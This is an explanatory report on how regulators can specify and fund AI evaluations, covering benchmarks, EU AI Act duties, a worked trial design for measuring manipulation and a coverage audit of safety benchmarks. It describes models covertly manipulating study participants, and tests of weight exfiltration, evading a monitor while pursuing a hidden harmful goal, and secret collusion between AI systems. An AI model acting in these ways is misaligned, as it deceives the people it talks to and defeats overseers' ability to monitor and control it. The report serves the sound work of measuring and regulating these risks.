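# How to steer research on AI evaluations toward what regulators need measured

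## What evaluations are, who builds them and how research is paid for

An AI evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone can run several models on the same test and compare the results. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. Governments now depend on evaluations too. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them.

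There are plenty of tests that are easy to build, but many of the measurements that regulators need are weak or missing. Anyone who wants to change this has to ask why evaluations relevant to safety lag behind convenient ones, and which ways of funding research have moved other fields towards the measurements that somebody needed.

### An easy evaluation and a hard one

A multiple-choice question set is one of the simplest kinds of benchmark. Someone writes, for example, a thousand science questions, each with four possible answers, and keeps a key. A script sends the questions to a model, compares the chosen letters with the key and reports the percentage correct. Blind guessing would score about 25%. Nobody has to judge the answers, and the same script works on later models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US national measurement institute,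 describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though unable to meet every objective. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least some answers by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the key.

A regulator might instead want to know whether talking to a model changes people's views. No answer key exists for that, because the effect happens in a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured it for Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by Google DeepMind, which also ran the research. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and split them across nine studies, each on public policy, finance or health. Each participant marked a view on a scale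 from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards slanted towards one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side under hidden instructions. Everyone then marked their view again and got a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. Slanted reading changes minds too, so the card readers served as a control group for measuring what the conversation added.

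The model beat the cards clearly on finance and less clearly on public policy. On health, people who talked to one version of the model were less likely to strengthen their initial belief than people who read the cards. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons. So a result from one country or topic may not hold in another, and each new model has to be tested with new participants.

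The same study helps to distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do), two terms that recur in regulation. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of its replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. The lower figure comes closer to measuring propensity, since nobody had asked the model to manipulate. Yet the two groups of participants often showed no significant difference in how many changed their views or acted on them. Counting tactics therefore cannot replace a trial with people, and a regulator who cares about both the tactics and their effects needs to measure each.

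Such trials are expensive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers paid random crowd workers £12 an hour to do the persuading, elite debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140, with top prizes of £1,000 for the debaters and canvassers. Before the main experiments, they ran a separate tournament of 9,475 conversations to find talented amateurs. The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. But when the researchers held a model to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

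### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing its name refers to. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on textbook linear-algebra questions, which a tester can measure directly, with "mathematical reasoning," an abstraction that a tester can measure only through proxies.

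Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, as an example. Its makers wanted to test reasoning, but a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to score well. It may also have seen the questions during training; scores fell significantly when other researchers posed new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths. It is a problem, however, to treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

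In medicine the confusion can do damage. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes an image model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. The model had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, so a hospital that trusted the score would have had a tool for finding patients who were already being treated. The model's performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that contained drains.

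Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Spending more on a test does not solve this problem. Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of view as an effect, though honest argument may have caused some of those changes. They therefore call the quantity "persuasive efficacy", and a regulator would be wrong to read it as a measure of manipulation alone.

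### What a regulator does with a measurement

A regulator may need a measurement to set a threshold, a score above which a model counts as dangerous and extra duties apply. It may also need one to check compliance, for instance whether a company's safeguards work as well as promised, or to decide whether to intervene, perhaps by restricting a release. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to act on public scores, incident reports and press coverage, so errors in a test carry over into their decisions. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a reckless release, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, while one that is too strict holds back useful models and may lose credibility before a real danger appears.

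### Who builds evaluations, and for what reward

University groups publish benchmarks as papers, and academic careers advance through papers and citations. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarking. They report that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets less prestige than work on models, and that a culture of leaderboards leaves little reward for insight or explanation. A trial with thousands of paid participants takes a long time to produce one paper, so academics have less career incentive to run one.

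AI companies build evaluations to guide training and to market their models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Only the companies hold some kinds of information, such as where their training data came from or what working conditions their content moderators have. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and learned that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement. Still, the manipulation trial shows that a company will sometimes pay for a hard evaluation. Google DeepMind first reported results from it in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. It may matter that harmful manipulation is covered by the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how providers can meet their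 duties under the AI Act.

Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and a growing number of commercial firms. Non-profits depend on their donors and reputation, firms depend on their clients, and both depend on developers for access to the models. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that outside evaluations typically happen when a company volunteers for one or commissions and pays for it. They compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for their own ratings and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. Kalkar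 and colleagues work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in how evaluations are funded, but the comparison is fair. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and disputes over what those evaluators may publish began almost at once.

Government institutes are the newest producers of evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, has substantially fewer resources. AISI staff helped to run the persuasion experiments against debaters and canvassers, which few university groups could have afforded alone. These institutes depend on the continued support of ministers rather than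 on papers or sales, so their priorities can shift with the government's. They also need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) guide advises outside evaluators on automated testing. It warns that deciding to automate scoring creates pressure to measure what a machine can score instead of what is really of interest, a warning that applies to everyone who produces evaluations.

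### Push funding, pull funding and the ways to pay

Push funding pays for work before there are results, while pull funding promises money for a result and pays once someone delivers it. A push funder can start with a rough idea of what it wants, but it loses its money if the work fails. Pull funding moves that risk to the researchers, which excludes people who cannot afford to work unpaid until the end. It also requires the funder to describe success in advance, precisely enough to recognise it, which is easy for a question set and much harder for a trial of persuasion.

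| Way to pay | How it works | Push or pull |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted grant | A funder names a topic in advance, often through a request for applications, and supports the proposals it likes best. | Push |
| Inducement prize | A funder states a problem, announces a reward and pays for the first or best solution. | Pull |
| Bounty | A funder publishes criteria and pays a fixed or hourly rate for each piece of work that meets them. Many people can earn one. | Pull |
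| Challenge competition | Entrants attempt the same task in a one-off contest, and the organiser ranks them. | Mostly pull |
| Shared test programme | An organiser repeats a test, usually every year, with common data and scoring for all participants. | Mixed: the organiser funds the test, and participants come for the comparison |
| Contract | A buyer specifies the work and pays a chosen supplier to do it. | Push if the buyer pays for time, pull if it pays on delivery |
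| In-house team | A government body hires staff and assigns them the work. | Push |
| Regulatory requirement | A regulator demands a measurement, or accepts one as proof of compliance, which gives companies a reason to pay for it. | Pull |

These arrangements overlap. NIST, which has an in-house team, also launched a programme in 2026 that tests outside models on data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person", and this requirement creates a contract with the reviewer. Either the authority or the bank picks the reviewer, but the bank pays in both cases.

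The source of research money is separate from how a funder distributes it. The Health Effects Institute, a US organisation that studies air pollution, takes money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. To limit the conflict of interest, it keeps the committees that assess its projects independent of the sponsors and of one another.

It also matters whether the money pays for running evaluations or for developing new ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose independent administrator would choose the evaluators. One of the fund's five accounts would pay for grants for shared methods, training and better access to information. The other four would cover the tests themselves, a reserve for repeats and incidents, public reporting, and administration. Some questions have no reliable evaluation method yet,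 and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose this. A larger testing budget would not by itself produce the missing methods.

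## Writing down what a regulator needs measured

Anyone who wants researchers to build a missing evaluation has to describe it first. Legal text is a poor description because legislators write about broad harms, such as negative effects on society as a whole, while a test developer needs to know what to count and which scores should cause concern.

### Measurement duties in EU law

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and assess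 and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The article doesn't specify any tests or passing scores, and standardised protocols hardly exist yet. When NIST consulted on its guide to automated benchmarks in early 2026, it described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

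- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

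An appendix adds 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that may give rise to systemic risks. The capabilities include long-term planning, evading human oversight, automating AI research and recognising when the model is being evaluated. The propensities include discriminatory bias, lawlessness, "colluding" with other AI systems and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Some entries are almost specific enough to measure. For example, a tester can count how often a model invents a fact. Others, such as misalignment with human values, are harder to test because people would first disagree about how to define them.

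The wording of a risk sometimes settles part of the test's design. Samwald and colleagues describe the weapons and cyber risks as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do. Both descriptions imply a comparison, so a virology quiz alone is not enough, and a tester has to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Researchers call the difference uplift, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating it. Loss of control is harder to test because nobody can safely stage it. A tester has to choose contributing factors to measure, such as the capability to evade oversight and the propensity to resist modification, and then argue that together they indicate the risk.

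For each of the four risks, providers have to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. Providers must also leave a safety margin, partly because a test may fail to draw out a model's full ability. They may use other criteria for some risks that they identify themselves, but not for these four. Signatories have therefore promised measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, whether or not anybody knows how to measure it. Because each company sets its own tiers, two providers can both report that their models fall below the critical tier and mean different things. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission, will struggle to compare such reports unless it has its own specification.

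The Code sets firmer requirements for the quality of evaluations than for their content. A full evaluation needs internal validity (the result is accurate within the test setting), external validity (it also holds outside that setting) and reproducibility. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation. Providers must report all relevant results to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

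Lightweight benchmarks also have legal consequences here. A provider may skip outside evaluators for a given risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. If a regulator neglects these benchmarks because they are only a screen, the results may still determine which models get a proper examination.

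### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor providers, including how well they follow the Code, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

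Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures, up to the withdrawal or recall of a model. It can ask a provider to mitigate a risk because of an evaluation only if that evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. That phrase is the closest the Act comes to a pass mark, and somebody still has to turn it into a number.

The office began by sending providers a letter on 24 August titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients across the US, Europe and Asia.

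Many of the questions dealt with copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. The answers would describe company practice, but the office could not learn from them what a model can do. Starting with documents is sensible, since the Act allows an evaluation for compliance purposes only where documents are insufficient. But the letters gave test developers little indication of what evidence the office would accept.

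### California, New York and Washington

American law requires disclosure more than measurement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers choose their own tests and set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must publish a framework that describes those thresholds and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.

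SB 53's definition covers a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. It leaves out manipulation of opinion, so a developer could comply fully without testing for it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of the bill's text with language modelled on California's law.

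The federal arrangement is the hardest to write a specification for. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. As of early November, officials would not disclose how the framework works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so researchers cannot design tests to meet its criteria.

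### What a regulator's test needs beyond a benchmark

The specification for a regulator's evaluation differs from that for a research benchmark because the regulator may have to use the result against a company with the lawyers to challenge it. A research benchmark can succeed by ranking models and leading to more papers.

A description of what a regulator needs measured should begin with the decision that the result will inform. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises NIST's draft four-stage method for building a test from an organisation's own objectives instead of using an existing one. For a regulator, the objective might be to excuse a model from further testing or to take it off the market, and the consequences of error differ between the two. A screening test should almost never clear a dangerous model, but it can tolerate some false alarms because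 a false alarm leads only to extra testing. A test that supports a withdrawal has to avoid false alarms. The same questions can serve both purposes, but probably with different thresholds, which the regulator should set before anybody sees a score.

A threshold is of little use unless the measurement error is known. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and the threshold is 75%. The model meets the threshold on those 200 questions. But if they are a random sample of all the questions a tester could have asked, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy across that population runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, which includes the threshold. A regulator usually cares about the wider population, because real users will ask questions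 that aren't on the test.

Someone other than the original tester must also be able to repeat the work. They need the protocol, the scoring code, the instructions given to the model and the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced by then. Samwald and colleagues suggest that companies can show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office their data, code and methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Sharing test materials can expose the questions, however, and a company that knows them can train on them. The office may therefore want to keep some questions secret and let a second laboratory repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement.

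The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, helps keep testing secret by letting the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. The Commission can also request access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the provider's own employees can reach.

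Under the same regulation, a provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before it can be fined, and it receives the documents mentioned in them, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file without redactions if they agree not to share what they see, but the Commission's internal documents stay closed. A test developer should assume that a hostile expert will read the method closely and may see some of the questions, so it would be wise to keep an equivalent set in reserve.

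The company may also object to the people who ran the test. When the European Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could quickly shrink the pool of eligible experts, because so many outside evaluators depend on those providers.

Speed also matters. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding to do so, meaning one that looks sound on first examination. A quick test with a large but known error could support such an order while a slower test is still running.

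### Combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a way to use tests to decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, and so fall under Article 55. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the paper, but Vanschoren wrote it as an outside expert, and it does not represent the position of the centre or the Commission. He argues that capability scores are an incomplete guide because a model below the frontier may still be dangerous, for instance by facilitating cyberattacks. His "dual-trigger" framework would consider both a model's general capabilities and the harmful propensities that safety benchmarks reveal.

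Testing would have two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in chats with simulated users. A model that scored above a minimum threshold, or that was meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also take expensive tests for particular risks. A low-scoring model would generally skip these unless the first tests showed warning signs of manipulation or loss of control. An expert group would set the threshold and update the benchmarks about every six months.

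The staging makes sense because it saves the costly tests for the models most likely to need them. The propensity trigger has a weaker basis in the Act, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, but a much less capable model with harmful propensities might not qualify, however badly it scored.

Vanschoren acknowledges that the tests are also immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control. One of his examples is MakeMePay, an OpenAI benchmark in which one AI tries to talk another into handing over money, so it doesn't measure effects on people. In the manipulation trial by Akbulut and colleagues, counts of manipulative tactics were a poor guide to those effects, which is a reason to distrust simulated chats as a screen. A regulator should at least compare the simulated results with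 a human trial before exempting anyone based on them.

### A worked example: harmful manipulation

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. They stress multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A researcher could take this to mean measuring the effect of one argument or of months of chat, on ordinary voters or on a finance minister.

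The choice of what to measure can greatly change the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A company could cite the first figure and a campaigner the second, both from the same experiment.

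The emphasis on influence that people cannot detect supports using the covert figure, but the Code's risk tiers rest on capability, and the open conversation better shows what the model can do when someone sets out to use it. A specification can include both figures, but it must make clear which one the threshold applies to. The covert figure seems better for deciding whether to restrict a model, because the open figure would count against any model that argues well with people who know what it is doing. A 1-point shift is small for one person but may matter across the users of a popular chatbot.

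The size of effect that the regulator cares about also determines the cost. In a trial with two groups, or arms, one of which talks to the persuasive model while the other serves as a control, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

δ is the smallest effect the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. The table assumes that σ is 25 on a 100-point scale of opinion and that each participant costs £10.

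| Smallest effect to detect | People per arm | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | £196,000 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | £49,000 |
| 5 points | about 390 | about £7,800 |
| 21 points | 23 | £460 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the sample needed to detect it. A sample of 46 people is too small to justify restricting a model, but the last row shows why researchers can demonstrate open persuasion cheaply, while demonstrating covert persuasion takes a large budget.

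The £10 is probably too low for an eight-week trial. Participants also drop out, and if one in five did, the 1-point trial would have to recruit 12,250 people per arm. Asking everyone for their view at the start would mean far fewer people were needed, because analysts could then adjust for where each person began. If the first and last answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 3,500 people per arm would be enough, at a cost of about £71,000.

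Other requirements raise the cost again. With an 80% chance of detection, one trial in five would miss a model that shifts opinion by 1 point. Researchers commonly accept that, but a regulator who treats "no effect found" as clearance may not. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 16,200 people per arm and £325,000. Because results may not carry over between countries, the regulator might also want the original 1-point trial run separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would cost £4.7 million for one model and one topic.

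A first draft of the specification might look like this:

| Element | Draft for harmful manipulation |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to request mitigation from the provider under Article 93 |
| Quantity | Average change in opinion on a 100-point scale after eight weeks of use in which the model covertly argues one side, compared with people who use the same model without that instruction |
| Threshold | The effect counts as a concern if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 2 points |
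| Known error | An 80% chance of crossing the threshold if the true effect is 4 points |
| Repeatability | A second laboratory runs the trial with new participants, the same version of the model and the same protocol |
| Secrecy | The topics and hidden instructions stay secret until both trials end, and the provider switches off its logging |
| Defence against challenge | The testers lodge their analysis plan before recruiting anyone, hold spare topics in reserve and have had no contract with a provider in the past year |

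Under these terms the trial has to distinguish 4 points from 2, so it needs about 2,450 people per arm. The draft measures capability, because the testers tell the model to argue covertly. To measure propensity as well, they would need a third arm in which the model gets an ordinary commercial goal, such as selling a subscription, and no instruction to manipulate. The draft also leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, whom nobody could recruit in the thousands.

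The 2-point threshold is only an illustration. A trial can estimate how far a model moves people, but the regulator has to decide how much covert influence is too much. It has to decide this before inviting bids, because a 1-point threshold with the same proportions would need four times as many participants.

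## Checking which measurements are missing

After a regulator lists the measurements it needs, it should do a coverage audit to find out which ones existing tests supply and which are missing. A mistake in the audit may lead a funder to pay for a test that already exists, or to leave a need unmet because a benchmark's name suggests that it covers the subject.

### How to do a coverage audit

1. List the needs, with one row for each quantity that somebody has to measure. "Harmful manipulation" is too broad for a single row. It would hold both tests of whether a model refuses to write propaganda and tests of whether it changes people's minds.

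2. Collect the tests, using a rule fixed in advance. To learn what exists, search the research literature. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, combined keyword searches with citation trails and conference proceedings. To learn what companies rely on, start from the reports they publish with their models. Include trials with human participants, which an audit of benchmarks alone would miss.

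3. Label each test with the needs it serves, and separate its main subject from anything it touches in passing. An intermediate step between the law and the tests can help. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, matched benchmarks to specific harms and then matched the harms to the Code of Practice's four systemic risks.

4. Check the labels by having at least two people label the same sample independently. Li and colleagues took a shortcut here. The first author assigned the labels, and three language models then looked for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the labels, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, since the models had seen the existing labels.

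5. Count the tests in each row. A question with three labels is still one question, so adding up labels exaggerates coverage.

6. Judge the quality of whatever the count turns up. Reuel and colleagues, who audited reporting on social impacts such as bias and energy use, scored each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Companies' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. That scale measures how fully somebody reported a test, and a badly designed test can still earn a 3. A regulator should reserve the top score for tests that meet its specification, including a known measurement error.

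### Bench-2-CoP

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) audited benchmarks against the Code's capabilities and propensities. It used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the Code's appendix lists.

They listed 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had used, according to the companies' public reports, and chose five: MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects; BBQ, a test of social bias; CommonsenseQA; Big Bench Hard, a set of tasks that strong models had struggled with; and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The six contain 194,955 questions, 89% of them from MMLU and BBQ.

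There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled disagreements by discussion. Three models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

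κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a label fits one question in ten. Two people who each applied it to a random tenth of the questions would still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both had left it off. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two people actually agree on 95.5% of questions, kappa is (0.955 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.75. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.75 counts as "substantial" and a kappa of 0.82 as "almost perfect".

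The model then labelled all the questions, often giving one question several labels:

| Questions with the label | Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | None | Hallucination (104,640); discriminatory bias (56,249); unreliable performance (36,258) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Processing several kinds of media (9,502) | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857); lawlessness (1,353) |
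| 1 to 999 | Long-horizon planning (851); manipulation, persuasion and deception (642); controlling physical systems (277); using tools (191); learning new tasks (169); offensive cyber (31); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (17); self-reasoning (11); autonomy (5) | Misalignment with human intent or values (813); power-seeking or resisting changes to its goals (15) |
| 0 | Evading human oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; automating AI research | Colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems |

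Some of the larger counts mean little, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the questions about processing several kinds of media contain only text. One example is a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The misalignment questions mostly come from MMLU's philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Most of the hallucination questions also come from MMLU, because wrong answers to factual questions were labelled as hallucinations.

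Another count looks like a labelling error. The model marked 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether an AI uses its capabilities harmfully. It gave the hallucination label to exactly the same number, which suggests that it applied the two labels together. Difficult academic questions are unlikely to show whether a model would do harm, though Prandi and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the exam's makers were anticipating future risks.

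The kappa scores don't settle such doubts, because they mostly reflect the common labels. If the counts in the table are right, a sample of 597 would contain on average about 0.05 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a model that never used that label would have scored almost the same. The sample was also too small to show that a category is empty. Even if the experts found no question in it on evading oversight, up to about 0.5% of the corpus, or nearly 1,000 questions, could still have concerned it (at 95% confidence). An auditor who cares about a rare category should search for likely examples and check those by hand.

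### What the zeros show

The zeros are still believable for these six benchmarks, since exam questions involve no overseer for a model to evade. But the zeros do not describe the whole field, because Prandi and colleagues left out tests designed for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, is on their list of 23 but not among the six. They also excluded coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although programming skill surely matters for cyberattacks and for automating AI research.

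Tests already existed, or soon appeared, for most of the empty categories. RepliBench, from 2025, has 86 tasks on self-replication, such as copying a model's weights out of a system and obtaining computing power. SHADE-Arena, from the same year, gives a model a hidden harmful objective and tests whether the model can complete it while appearing harmless to a monitor. ColludeBench tests for secret coordination between AI systems in markets and auctions. Li and colleagues' survey includes all three but leaves out tests of pure capability, so it can't show whether tests of automated AI research exist.

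Prandi and colleagues say they wanted to compare legal requirements with the evidence companies commonly disclose, and that they knew of confidential testing by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Their selection is defensible for that purpose. But they also conclude that there is no standardised way to detect self-replication, and suggest that the AI Office use the gaps to issue calls for new methods. If the office had followed this advice without a wider search, it might have paid to duplicate RepliBench, which tests self-replication capabilities.

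### Why 88% coverage of manipulation is misleading

Prandi and colleagues also report coverage for each of the Code's four systemic risks. Coverage is 88.2% for harmful manipulation and below 2% for each of the other three. A reader could reasonably conclude that research on manipulation needs no more funding.

The Code does not say which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so the researchers decided that themselves. For manipulation, they added up five labels: hallucination (104,640), discriminatory bias (56,249), processing several kinds of media (9,502), misalignment (813) and manipulation (642). The total of 171,846 is 88.2% of 194,955, but it can count the same question more than once because many questions have several labels. If the researchers had also included unreliable performance, "coverage" would have reached 107%.

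Only the last of the five labels directly concerns manipulation. Its 642 questions make up 0.33% of the corpus, and they are exam-style questions rather than trials with people.

The same method inflates the lower figures. Cyber offence has 1,595 labels, of which 1,353 are for lawlessness and only 31 for offensive cyber capability. The weapons category has 3,396 labels, of which 17 concern weapons. Loss of control has 844, of which 813 are the misalignment questions, mostly from the philosophy exams. An audit should therefore show direct evidence separately from evidence about contributing factors, and never combine the two in one percentage.

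### What wider surveys found

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, so the field already has many tests. They warn that their hand-coded counts indicate trends rather than exact quantities, but the trends are strong.

Of the benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only known risks defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 searched for new instances of familiar risks, and only two could reveal problems that nobody had anticipated. The focus on known risks is less of a fault for a regulator than for a scientist, since the Code already names four risks that somebody has to test for. It matters more when searching for further risks, where a list of known dangers is little help.

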